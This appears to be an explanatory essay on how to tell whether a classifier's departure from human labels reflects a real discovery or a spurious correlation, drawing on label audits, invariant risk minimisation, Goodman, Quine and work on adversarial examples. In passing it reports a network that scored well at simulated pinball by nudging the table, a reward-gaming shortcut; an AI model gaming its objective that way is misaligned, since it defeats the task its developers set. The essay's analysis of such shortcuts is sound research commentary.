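# When an AI's category differs from the human one: telling a discovery from a spurious correlation

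## Specifications, labels, learned categories and what "spurious" means

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. A classifier is a machine-learning system that sorts cases into categories, such as photographs by the animal in them, or X-rays into healthy and diseased. People supply examples with the right answers, and the system then sorts new cases. Usually its answers match those that people would give. When they don't, the system may have found a real pattern that people overlooked, or it may have relied on a coincidence in the data. Both happen, and the answers alone may not show which one did. For example, a system that contradicts a doctor about an X-ray may be responding to a sign of disease that medical training leaves out, or to the hospital's marker in the corner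 of the film.

### Four things that can come apart

The human specification is what people intend a category to cover, whether or not they have written it down fully. For "cow", it includes calves, cows in barns and cows on a beach. The label is the answer that comes with a training case, such as the word "cow" next to a particular photograph. It stands in for the specification and may be wrong. The learned category is the set of cases that the trained system treats as belonging together, including cases outside its training data. The outcome is what people ultimately care about, such as the patient's health or the won game. Analytics India Magazine reported a related distinction by DeepMind researchers between a system's ideal specification (the wishes), its design specification (the blueprint) and its revealed specification (the behaviour).

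The source of the labels matters much more in medicine than in sorting holiday photographs of cows. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that most image classifiers learn to predict annotations that people made by looking at the same image, whereas a system that reads X-rays may have to predict the result of a biopsy, which nobody derived from the X-ray. A test against annotations counts every improvement on the annotators as a mistake, but a test against biopsy results will show when a system outperforms the people who read the scans.

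### Training, and the cow and the camel

During training, the system, usually a neural network (a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values), computes an answer for each labelled case, and a score called the loss measures how far the answers are from the labels. The training algorithm then shifts the values slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many times. No step refers to the human specification. Bell and Wang (2026) stress in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which of them the algorithm arrives at.

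Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the danger with a classifier for cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A network trained on them can reach a very low loss by calling green landscapes cows and beige landscapes camels. It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach. The labels were all correct and the specification was clear, but the network learned to classify landscapes instead of animals.

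Arjovsky and colleagues call the example of telling cows from camels a thought experiment, though people often retell it as a real one. The work they cite for it, *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) by Beery, Van Horn and Perona, contains no camels. It opens with three pictures of cows and the tags a commercial image-tagging service gave them. The service returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence for the animal in a pasture, tags such as "beach" and "water" but not "cow" for an animal at the seaside, and only "mammal" for the third. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) nevertheless credits Beery and colleagues with training a network to tell camels from cows.

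The effect also occurs in real networks, and *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) provides a benchmark for measuring it. The benchmark contains about 152,000 synthetic photographs of four dog breeds against six kinds of background. In its simpler half, each breed appears in training mostly on one background (97% of the time in one batch, 87% in another), and in the test only on a background that was paired with a different breed. A network that relied on background alone would get every test image wrong. On the hardest of these splits, an ordinarily trained network of modest size got about 66% right. It had therefore learned a good deal about dogs, but the backgrounds still caused it to misclassify about a third of the images. This mixture of cues that people would accept and cues that they would not is probably more typical of learned categories than the pure landscape detector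 of the thought experiment.

### Held-out tests and AUC

The standard check on a classifier is the held-out test. Developers set aside some labelled cases, train the classifier on the rest, and measure how often it is right on the cases it could not have memorised. They usually split the cases at random, so the test cases resemble the training cases, including in their accidental patterns. A classifier that detects the landscape instead of the cow passes such a test easily, because the held-out cows stand on grass too.

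Beery and colleagues measured how much error a random split can hide. They used images from camera traps, which are motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in one spot, so the background barely changes. They trained a classifier on images from some locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on images taken at those locations on different days and on images from nine new locations. Its error rate was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones, although the overall mix of species was similar. Cropping each image to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the ratio between them rose slightly, so the background does not explain the whole difference. Testing a model on data from places or populations that played no part in training is called external validation.

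Medical studies often report a model's performance as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a model gives three patients with a disease the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two healthy people the scores 0.5 and 0.2. The patient has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a patient and a healthy person, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Like an error rate, the AUC is calculated from the labels as given, so it measures the model's agreement with whoever or whatever supplied them.

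### When the system and the label disagree

The disputed cases are those on which the system and the human label disagree. Suppose the system answers "camel" and the label is "cow". If the photograph shows a cow on sand, the system is wrong. If it shows a camel that an annotator mislabeled, the label is wrong. If it shows both animals but the rules allow only one answer, the specification is at fault.

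That last case is common in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that has long been a standard test of image classifiers. Bell and Wang describe a picture labeled "tench", a freshwater fish, that shows a person holding up a catch. The classes include "scuba diver" and "sturgeon" but not "person" or "angler", so "tench" is the only permitted answer, even though the picture is as much about the angler as the fish.

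*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured how often each explanation holds by running 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet over the 50,000 images of its validation set, which independent teams had since relabelled by hand. According to the main relabelling, 11.1% of all the original labels were wrong. Among the images that ResNet-50, a well-known network, got wrong, the share was 28%. All 66 classifiers failed on 1,892 images. Of those that the relabellers could decide, 61% had a wrong original label, and another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object in which no classifier named anything that was really there.

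So when many systems unanimously reject an ImageNet label, the label is more likely wrong than right. The exact share of these labels that are wrong depends on who does the relabelling (it is 69% by the other team's answers), and the two teams agreed on whether a label was right for only 86% of images. The 66 networks were also trained on the same photographs, so their answers are far from independent. Still, Guo found nearly the same relation between unanimity and wrong labels with models trained on other data and in other ways.

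An earlier audit is less favorable to the software. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to select the 5,440 ImageNet validation images whose labels a network's predictions contradicted most strongly, then showed each image to five paid reviewers. A majority upheld the original label for 2,524 images and preferred the algorithm's alternative for 1,428, about a quarter. Reviewers saw both objects in 597 images and neither in 293, and they reached no majority on the remaining 598.

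Northcutt and colleagues also found that, on images with wrong labels, larger networks gave the wrong label more often than smaller ones and the corrected label less often. People's labeling errors follow patterns, and a network with enough capacity learns those patterns. Agreement with the label therefore doesn't prove that the learned category matches the specification.

Both audits settle disputes by asking people to look again, which works for fish and dogs. But if a system responded to a real pattern that no reviewer could see, reviewers would side with the original label and both audits would record a system error. The results show that disagreement is often informative, but this method can detect only cases where people accept the system's answer once someone points it out.

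### What machine-learning researchers mean by "spurious"

Researchers usually call a cue like the green pasture a spurious correlation. In statistics, the term means that two things vary together although neither causes the other, but machine learning researchers use it much more loosely. Bell and Wang surveyed that use in an article for the journal *Big Data & Society*. They searched Semantic Scholar for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and found 713 papers with at least one citation and a freely available text. From a random sample of 200, they judged 49 relevant and added 16 much-cited works from the bibliographies. They first read these 65 closely and separately, then worked out a coding scheme together. They applied the scheme to the remaining 513 papers, 222 of which were relevant, bringing the total to 287.

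They found four working meanings, plus a small group of papers that used a causal definition. One paper could fall under several headings.

| A correlation is spurious if it ... | Papers | Share of 287 | What someone has to settle first |
|---|---|---|---|
| does not generalise to unseen data | 126 | 44% | which unseen data count |
| is irrelevant to the task | 104 | 36% | what exactly the task is |
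| is socially or ethically harmful | 80 | 28% | which harms to avoid |
| is not one that a human would use | 53 | 18% | how humans do the task |
| is not causal | 12 | 4% | what would change if one altered the feature |

The percentages depend on a small team's reading of the papers. Many papers never define the term, so the team had to infer its meaning from how they motivate their work. A recount might shift the figures by some points but would be very unlikely to turn 12 papers into a majority. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is seldom a property of the data and more often reflects what a developer expects of the system. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, for example, the chest X-ray model relied on a metal token that technicians place on the patient, and Bell and Wang note that a critic could object to this on any of the four grounds.

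A single paper often uses "spurious" in more than one sense. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a survey of remedies, begins with the statistical sense, in which the relation is coincidental or due to an outside variable. It also describes spurious features as "non-essential" ones whose link to the label tends to shift in the real world, such as background, texture and secondary objects. These are three different criteria. For example, the background of a photograph can be non-essential for naming the animal and still have a stable link to it, as water does with fish.

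### The causal definition

On the causal definition, a correlation between a feature and a label is spurious if no causal link between them accounts for it. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) states this with a causal graph, which has a point for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another. A correlation between two variables is spurious if no arrow joins them. A typical source is a confounder, a third factor linked to both the input and the label, such as the hospital or the patient's age. Another is a dataset artefact, a cue that comes from how people collected the data, such as a hospital's marker on its X-rays.

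The definition is attractive because it suggests an experiment in which we change the feature, leave everything else alone, and see what happens. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) turns this into a requirement that a classifier's prediction stay the same when someone changes only the factor that shouldn't matter. For example, if the same cow is shown on sand, the classifier should still label it "cow".

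One difficulty with the causal definition is that a correlation can be non-causal and still useful. Bell and Wang give the example of the moon, whose phase affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. The two are correlated, although raising the tide would not change the light. The correlation is spurious by the causal definition, but a system that found it would have discovered a stable fact of nature, which someone without tide tables could use to predict the tides from the brightness of the nights.

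The other difficulty is that a useful feature may not cause the label it predicts. A tumour causes both a shadow on the X-ray and a positive biopsy, but the shadow does not cause the biopsy result. On a literal reading, the correlation between shadow and biopsy is therefore spurious too, because it comes from a common cause, yet radiology depends on it. To avoid calling it spurious, one has to make the disease itself the variable of interest and allow causation to run from disease to image. Lynch and colleagues do something like this when they define a non-causal feature as one that neither causes the class nor results from it.

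Language makes the sorting harder. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, used a toy grammar to show that a word can correlate with a label even when changing the word would not change the label, and that the correlation can be missing when changing the word would change the label. He argues that because almost every word correlates with the label to some extent, deciding which correlations are a threat requires knowledge of the subject. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates features that are irrelevant to the label from features that are necessary but not sufficient to determine it. The word "not" in a film review would be an example of the second kind, because deleting it may reverse the verdict but its presence alone does not make a review negative. A classifier should neither rely on such a word alone nor ignore it.

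### Correlations that stay stable

In 2019 Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a criterion that does not require a causal graph. They call a correlation spurious if we do not expect it to hold in future as it held in the past. To apply the criterion, they keep data from different sources in separate "environments" instead of shuffling them together. If 80% of the cows stand on pasture in photographs from one country and 90% in photographs from another, the link between cows and grass is strong but varies between environments, which shows that it is spurious.

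A small worked example in their paper shows why ordinary training goes wrong. Let $X_1$ be a cause of $Y$, the quantity to predict, and $X_2$ an effect of it, with random noise at each step:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

The noise level $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. Predicting it from both variables gives $X_1$ a weight of $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, or about 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. The two-variable rule is unstable because its weights change between environments, but it is far more accurate on the available data. Its average squared error in the first environment is about 0.9, against 10 for the stable rule,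 so any procedure that only minimises error will choose it. If something other than $Y$ then sets $X_2$ to a million, the two-variable prediction will be off by nearly a million, while the prediction from $X_1$ alone will be unaffected.

Their method, invariant risk minimisation, looks for a representation of the input for which the same classifier is the best possible in every training environment. They tested it on handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task was to tell low digits from high ones, and they deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the images so that a classifier using only shape could not score above 75%. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in training but 17.1% in the test, far below guessing. Invariant risk minimisation reached 70.8% in training and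 66.9% in the test.

Later work has cast more doubt on the method than on the idea behind it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) questions whether a predictor that is invariant across the training environments will always do well in new ones. On the dog photographs of Lynch and colleagues, the method averaged about 61% with a small network, slightly below the 63% of ordinary training. According to *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), the method works only if the spurious correlations vary across the training environments while the relevant ones stay fixed. No algorithm can remove this condition. If cows stood on grass equally often in every country, the method would treat grass as part of what makes something a cow. Conversely, it might reject a genuine sign of disease because the sign shows up differently on two makes of scanner.

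Stability and causation are also less closely linked than they seem. In the worked example, $Y$ causes $X_2$, so the correlation between them is not a coincidence. Arjovsky and colleagues state that a predictor stays optimal under every change their theory allows only if it uses the direct causes of $Y$ and nothing else. A shadow on an X-ray is an effect of the disease, so a radiologist who relies on it would fail that standard along with the network. Limiting the changes, for example to those that leave X-ray machines working roughly as they do now, makes the standard usable.

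### What follows for a category that differs from ours

If "spurious" means "not what a human would use", a category better than ours is spurious by definition, and no result could ever count in its favour. Few people would defend this definition if it were stated outright, and as Bell and Wang remark, it fits poorly with the aim of building systems that outperform doctors. But people can adopt it unintentionally through practices that look sensible. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) offers a checklist in which experts flag variables that are "clinically implausible causes" of the outcome. This is a good way to catch a surgical instrument that happens to appear mostly in advanced cases, but it would flag a real but unknown sign of disease just as readily, because such a sign also seems implausible when it is first discovered. A flag is a reason to investigate,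 and the mistake is to treat it as the result of the investigation.

Relevance to the task has a similar weakness. It assumes a finished specification, and in the interesting disputes people are unsure of the specification. Harm is a separate matter, since a correlation can be real even when a system should not act on it. Bell and Wang give the example of online abuse. Minority groups are frequent targets of it, and a filter that uses this fact will penalise harmless posts that mention them.

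The remaining meaning, generalisation, is the most common of the four and the only one that a test on new data can settle. No rule generalises to all conceivable conditions, so somebody has to specify which cases matter. A system that tells cows from camels by the grass or sand in the background will do very well on photographs of Alpine dairy farms and Saharan caravans. Whether that is good enough depends on whether it will ever have to classify a cow on a beach. Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely name the conditions they have in mind, and that the result of a test can change depending on whether "new data" means another city or another continent.

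A shortcut is a rule that scores well on the available test data but fails under conditions that the task was meant to cover. For example, a classifier that relies on grass to recognize cows is using a shortcut if it is also meant to recognize cows on beaches. This definition doesn't depend on whether a human would use the rule, so a learned category can differ from the labels without being a shortcut, as long as it works wherever people need it to. A high score isn't enough to show that a system has found such a category, because the score measures agreement with the labels, which may be wrong in the disputed cases. The evidence has to come from something that the annotators did not decide, such as a biopsy or the result of a game.

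## Arguments that a learned category can differ from the human one and still be real

A category that departs from the human one and still works wherever people need it may sound like a contradiction. Philosophers debated a version of the question long before neural networks existed, because people also have to extend their categories from a few known cases to all the rest. The argument that a machine could do this differently from us, and do it well, has four steps:

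1. Any finite set of examples fits many different rules.
2. A learner therefore needs some built-in tendency to settle on one rule instead of another.
3. A neural network's tendencies differ from a person's.
4. So a network and a person can learn from the same examples, agree on all of them, and disagree about a new case.

### Two rules for the same leaves

Suppose a botanist collects six leaves from two species of tree and labels them.

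| Length (cm) | Width (cm) | Length ÷ width | Species |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 2.67 | A |
| 9 | 4 | 2.25 | A |
| 10 | 4 | 2.50 | A |
| 4 | 3 | 1.33 | B |
| 5 | 4 | 1.25 | B |
| 5 | 3 | 1.67 | B |

Suppose a botanist has six leaves, each labelled as species A or B. One rule assigns a leaf to A if it is longer than 6.5 cm, and another assigns it to A if it is at least twice as long as it is wide. Both rules classify all six leaves correctly. The botanist then finds a leaf 5 cm long and 2 cm wide, which is B by the length rule and A by the shape rule. The six labels aren't enough to show which species it belongs to, but a genetic test could, and so could a fact about the trees, such as that species A's leaves keep their proportions as they grow.

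Many more than two rules usually fit. Suppose three yes-or-no features describe each case, so that there are 8 possible cases. A rule assigns yes or no to each of them, which makes $2^8 = 256$ rules. If we know the labels of six cases, four rules still fit, and for each of the two remaining cases, two of the four rules give yes and two give no. In general, with $n$ features and $m$ different labelled cases, the number of rules that fit is

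$$2^{\,2^n - m}$$

and they always split evenly on any unlabelled case. With 20 features and a thousand labelled cases, this number has more than 315,000 digits.

The examples alone therefore give no reason to prefer one answer about a new case over another. Machine-learning researchers call whatever else leads a model to one answer an inductive bias. In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, the philosopher Florian Boge (2024) describes such biases as arguably necessary for success in the real world. His example is AlphaFold2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, whose designers used facts about geometry and physics to narrow down the possible outputs. Other biases arise unplanned from a network's structure and training procedure.

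A person's biases come from human senses, upbringing and knowledge, so it would be surprising if a network's biases matched them. Boge cites tests in which simulated snow or fog caused networks to misclassify images. Heavier snow was not generally more likely to cause errors, although it hides more of the object from a human viewer.

### Goodman's "grue"

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 how hard it is to distinguish natural rules from contrived ones, which makes it hard to dismiss a machine's rule as a mistake because it seems contrived. David Hume had argued two centuries earlier that past regularities do not by themselves justify predictions. Goodman accepted this, as *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) explains, and asked why we still treat some generalisations, which he called "projectible", as legitimate conjectures and dismiss others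 that the data support equally well.

His example uses an invented colour word, "grue". An object is grue if someone examines it before some future date $t$ and it is green, or if nobody examines it before $t$ and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, so it is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well. For an emerald first dug up after $t$, however, the first hypothesis predicts green and the second predicts blue.

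According to the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Goodman considered excluding "grue" because its definition mentions a date or because it combines two simpler colours, and found that neither reason works. Let "bleen" be the reverse of "grue", meaning blue for things examined before $t$ and green for everything else. People who grew up with these two words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before $t$, and otherwise bleen", so to them green would be the contrived colour with a date in its definition.

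Preferring the simpler hypothesis doesn't help either. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out that simplicity depends on the language. "All emeralds are green" is shorter in English than the hypothesis that emeralds are green until 2030 and blue afterwards, but it is longer in a language that has "grue" and "bleen" instead of "green" and "blue". Goodman concluded that we favour "green" only because it is entrenched, meaning that people have long used it to classify and justify things. Buckner remarks that, for all we know, this entrenchment is an accident of history.

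*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* disputes this pessimistic conclusion. It compares the riddle to a joke about people who believe that the future won't resemble the past, and who defend this belief by saying that it has never worked before. On this view, anyone who defines basic concepts "against the grain of the world" should expect clumsy descriptions and failed predictions. Tom Burke considers a similar reply, that science may do better to presume that continuity and projectability are in some sense real. Both replies are plausible, but neither gives a way to recognise the grain of the world in advance.

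The problem also arises in practical software. *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (2019) describes a hiring program trained on twenty years of résumés from a firm with a history of bias against women. "Well qualified" and "similar to the people this firm used to hire" might fit those records equally well, and a general preference for simple rules would not exclude the second, which is unfair.

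Goodman's argument removes one objection to a machine's category, because a category that looks contrived in our vocabulary is not necessarily wrong. But the argument gives no reason to trust the category. "Grue" fits every observation so far, and it would still be foolish to rely on it. By definition, no observation before $t$ can separate green from grue, but a network's rule often differs from ours on cases that someone can check today, such as the 5 cm leaf or a cow on a beach.

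### Quine on similarity

W. V. Quine proposed an answer in "Natural Kinds" (1969). He argued that we expect the next emerald to be green because two green emeralds are more similar to each other than a green one and a blue one that both count as grue. Green things, or at least green emeralds, form a kind. This answer relies on similarity, and Quine admitted that the general notion of similarity has dubious scientific standing.

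Quine appealed to evolution to explain why our sense of similarity works. Ancestors who grouped things in ways that matched the regularities of nature made better predictions, so they were more likely to survive and have children. We notice green and not grue because noticing green was useful. In a passage that *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reproduces, he added that this sense changes as a person matures, and that science eventually develops standards of similarity based on its own theories. For example, people once counted whales as fish because of their shape, but biologists now class them as mammals. Buckner quotes Quine's prediction that mature sciences would "slough off the muddy old notion of kind or similarity piecemeal".

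The evolutionary argument supports human categories best where our ancestors' lives depended on them, as with ripe fruit or dangerous animals. It offers little support for our judgement of X-rays or protein chains, which our ancestors never had to classify. Buckner likewise sees little reason to suppose that evolution equipped us for such subjects. But the argument does not favour the network's categories there either. Training is the nearest thing a network has to natural selection, and it rewards success on one collection of data, even when that success relies on coincidences in the data.

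Quine's claim about mature science is more helpful for defending a machine's category, because it allows a category to be scientifically respectable even if it strikes people as unnatural. But the category must fit a great deal of other evidence. Biologists stopped classifying whales as fish because the new classification fitted so much other evidence about anatomy and descent. A high test score alone does not meet that condition.

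### Signal, noise and artefacts

Buckner applied this debate to neural networks because of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a network but not people. In the best-known case, a change invisible to people made a network classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Researchers first suspected that networks were responding to random quirks of their training data. Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues then suggested that networks rely on patterns that also help them classify ordinary photographs. These patterns are called non-robust features because a change too small for people to see can reverse them.

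A pattern that helps to predict new cases isn't random noise, but it may not be signal, that is, a property of the thing itself. Buckner's main point is that it could instead be a processing artefact, a repeatable pattern produced by the interaction of an instrument or network with the world. Artefacts can be very good predictors, but they mislead people who don't know where they come from.

The Doppler effect is an everyday example. If a train approaches at 30 metres per second with its horn sounding at 400 hertz, a person on the platform hears about 438 hertz, then about 368 hertz as the train moves away. The horn's note stays the same, though a naive listener would conclude that it changes as the train passes. Someone who knows the cause can work out the train's speed from the shift, and weather forecasters use the same principle to measure how fast a distant source is approaching.

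Buckner gives an example from his own experience. When he cycled through a certain forest in Germany on sunny days, the light flickering through the trees reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across a person's field of vision. He had no other visual migraines while he was in the country, so the aura perfectly predicted that he was cycling through that forest on a sunny day, but nobody would call it a feature of the forest.

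The Gibbs phenomenon is a closer parallel to the mathematics of a network. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves, in what is called a Fourier series. For a signal that switches abruptly between −1 and 1, the sum of the first $N$ waves is

$$S_N(x) = \frac{4}{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\sin\big((2k-1)x\big)}{2k-1}$$

With 5 waves, the sum overshoots next to each switch, peaking at about 1.18 instead of 1, at 0.31 from the switch. With 125 waves, the peak is still about 1.18, but it is only 0.013 from the switch. Adding waves moves the overshoot closer to the switch but doesn't remove it, so the overshoot is a very good way to locate the signal's jumps, though not to estimate its height.

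Whether to remove the overshoot depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to time the phases of a heartbeat from an electrocardiogram may welcome it, because it accentuates sudden changes. Someone who reads the heart's voltage from the electrocardiogram to set a pacemaker could make a serious mistake. Buckner observes that engineers often define an artefact as something undesired. By that definition, the same pattern can be an artefact in one project and not in another. He mentions a *Star Trek* film whose director deliberately added lens flares, of which a fan counted 721.

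How a pattern arises is a matter of fact, and only the decision to use it depends on the purpose.

Buckner warns against dismissing a pattern because people can't perceive it. Many animals, and a few humans, have four types of colour receptor instead of the usual three. A patch of feathers that looks dull to us may be conspicuous to another bird, and a biologist who ignored the difference could misunderstand the species' mating display. The additional colours depend on the observer's eyes, as an artefact depends on the instrument, but they also depend on a property of the feathers. We can measure the light that the feathers reflect without seeing the colours ourselves, but nobody has an equivalent measurement for many of the features that networks use.

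Buckner suggests intervention as one way to tell the difference. Medication that stopped the migraine aura would not change the forest, which confirms that the aura isn't part of it. He applies the same idea to networks that predict how a protein folds, possibly by detecting "interaction fingerprints", complicated patterns spread over the whole molecule. If chemists could use these patterns to produce a chosen fold, that would be strong evidence that the patterns are not artefacts. He concedes that this requirement may be too strict for some sciences, where researchers can only check that a pattern holds in many different situations.

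### Evidence that links a model to the world

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to be about, is what limits our understanding. In her view, looking inside the network is usually the wrong way to find out where a pattern comes from.

She begins with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which has no hidden parts. Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. The board ended up segregated. This shows how a mild preference could divide a city by race, but not that any real city became segregated that way. To find that out, researchers had to study how people choose where to live, and learning more about the coins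 would not have helped.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- A network that identifies melanoma from photographs of the skin has low link uncertainty, because doctors already have extensive evidence connecting the appearance of a mole with cancer.
- Deep Patient, which predicts diseases from medical records, has more. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, and its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the frequency of the tests reveals little. This suggests that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests.
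- A network that guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites has the most. With five photographs per person, it reached an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its developers, Wang and Kosinski, took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, although they acknowledged that it was also picking up grooming and the conventions of profile pictures.

The last example shows that a category can predict well without being the one its makers think they have found. But the comparison has a weakness as a test for discoveries. The melanoma network does best partly because it relies on the kind of evidence that dermatologists already accept. A completely new sign of disease would begin with high link uncertainty even if it were genuine. Sullivan answers that such a pattern is a hypothesis, which clinical trials or long-term studies can confirm or refute.

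In later work, Sullivan treats machine-learning models as highly idealised toy models, which can be useful even though they don't resemble what they model (*Do ML models represent their targets?*). She also argues that a model needs stronger external validation when a mistaken conclusion risks harm (*Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*). A pattern might therefore be good enough to justify a study but not an operation.

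Sara Pernille Jensen, in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (2025; published in *Synthese* in 2026), thinks that Sullivan overstates how much these models explain. Schelling made up his rules, whereas a machine-learning model starts from observations and so already has an empirical basis. According to Jensen, we still lack knowledge of the causal mechanism behind the dependency that the model has found. She calls this "mechanism uncertainty" and proposes treating such models as phenomenological, meaning that they describe a regularity without explaining it. *Machine learning and theory-ladenness* (*Synthese*, 2026) also compares the two kinds of model and concludes that building a machine-learning model is mostly independent of the theories of the science concerned.

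A good example of a phenomenological model is Rydberg's formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits, which Boge discusses in another connection:

$$\frac{1}{\lambda} = R\left(\frac{1}{n^2} - \frac{1}{m^2}\right)$$

Here $R$ is a constant, and $n$ and $m$ are whole numbers. With $n = 2$ and $m = 3$, the formula gives about 656 nanometres, the wavelength of hydrogen's red line. Rydberg had no concept of the atom that would explain the formula, and it later influenced Niels Bohr when he developed one.

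Jensen's account makes it easier to accept that a category can be well supported and still unexplained. But an empirical basis is not enough to distinguish a sign of disease from a dataset artefact such as a hospital's marker, because both are present in the data and both may predict the label. They differ in the mechanism that links them to the label.

### Clever Hans and Actually Smart Hans

Boge argues that today's networks don't have concepts in the full sense, because they can't connect a concept to other meaningful concepts and revise it through experience, as a person can. In his view, a network that seems to have learned a concept has instead developed a "functional concept proxy", something that plays the same causal role as the concept within a certain set of tasks but fails to do so in some task outside that set.

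One of Boge's examples is SciNet, a network that Iten and colleagues trained to predict the motion of a pendulum from its past positions. The information had to pass through a middle layer with only three units. After training, the activity of one unit matched the damping constant in the physicists' equation, another matched the spring constant, and the third was barely active. Nobody had given the network either concept. Boge would still not say that the network understood damping, since it had no concept of a pendulum, but for this task the unit served the same function as the concept of damping.

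Good performance can rest on a misguided proxy. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, until an investigation found that he was reacting to subtle cues from his trainer. Boge describes a network that found a shortcut in simulated pinball, getting excellent scores by nudging the table instead of using the flippers. A real machine would soon have ended the game for tilting.

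Boge adds the opposite case, which he calls the "Actually Smart Hans" problem. A network might succeed by responding to features that hold across large, complicated data and are valuable for science, but for which no human has a concept. Buckner presents this possibility mainly as an opportunity, but Boge considers it a problem because predictions would improve while the scientists who relied on them fell behind in understanding.

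The two horses would look the same on a test that resembles the training data. One could try to tell them apart by examining the network's middle layer, as researchers did with SciNet, but Boge points out that this was easy only because they already knew which quantities to compare with the units. They would have had nothing to plot for a quantity that physicists had never thought of.

He also resists describing what networks learn as "alien concepts". Suppose a police officer who has seen only a photograph of a wanted criminal fails to recognise him in person because the criminal is wearing a little make-up. We would doubt the officer's competence before concluding that he has a foreign way of classifying faces. This is a reasonable warning about features that a trivial change can overturn, but it is less convincing for a pattern that survives such changes. Even a fragile pattern may carry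 information, as the Doppler shift does.

### The objection that an ungraspable pattern explains nothing

Even if a machine's category is real, it may be of little use to science. Many philosophers think the purpose of explanation is understanding, and an explanation based on a feature no human can grasp would not provide it. For example, Boge quotes a staff member of Foldit, an online game in which players fold proteins, who wrote in January 2020 that AlphaFold had improved the prediction of protein structures without directly increasing our understanding of how a protein's sequence determines its structure. Later that year, AlphaFold's successor, AlphaFold2, predicted about two-thirds of the test structures to within experimental accuracy, but that did not by itself provide the missing understanding.

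Buckner accepts that inscrutable features probably won't give people a feeling of understanding, but he replies that ease of understanding is only one of several explanatory virtues. An explanation can also be precise, factually accurate, robust to changing background conditions, and consistent with the rest of a science. A category that had these other virtues might deserve a place in an explanation even if nobody could picture it, and scientists could weigh those virtues against its obscurity.

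The reply is stronger for some of these virtues than for others. Researchers can measure precision, accuracy and stability without understanding the category, by comparing predictions based on it with experiments under varied conditions. Fitting it in with the rest of a science is harder, because someone has to say how the category relates to familiar quantities, and nobody can yet do this for an inscrutable category. But a missing explanation is not evidence that the category is an artefact. Rydberg's formula gave the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits before anyone could explain why it worked, although the formula was at least short enough to write down.

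## Experiments on what image classifiers learn

Philosophical arguments can show that a network might rely on real patterns that people miss, but only experiments can show whether it does. Many of these experiments use adversarial examples, which are images altered to make a network misclassify them, like the panda that a network labeled a "gibbon" after a change invisible to people. To make a network call a dog a cat, a program calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's score for "cat", moves all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeats this within a limit on the total change. The program changes only the image and leaves the network's internal values as training set them. The altered images often fool other networks too, even ones with a different design. Researchers call this transfer, and it would be surprising if each network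 had learned only random quirks of its own.

### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that attacks work by changing non-robust features, and gave these a formal definition. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. In a task with two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label. It is robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each image:

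$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

A useful feature is non-robust if the second condition fails for every $\gamma\ge 0$, so an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

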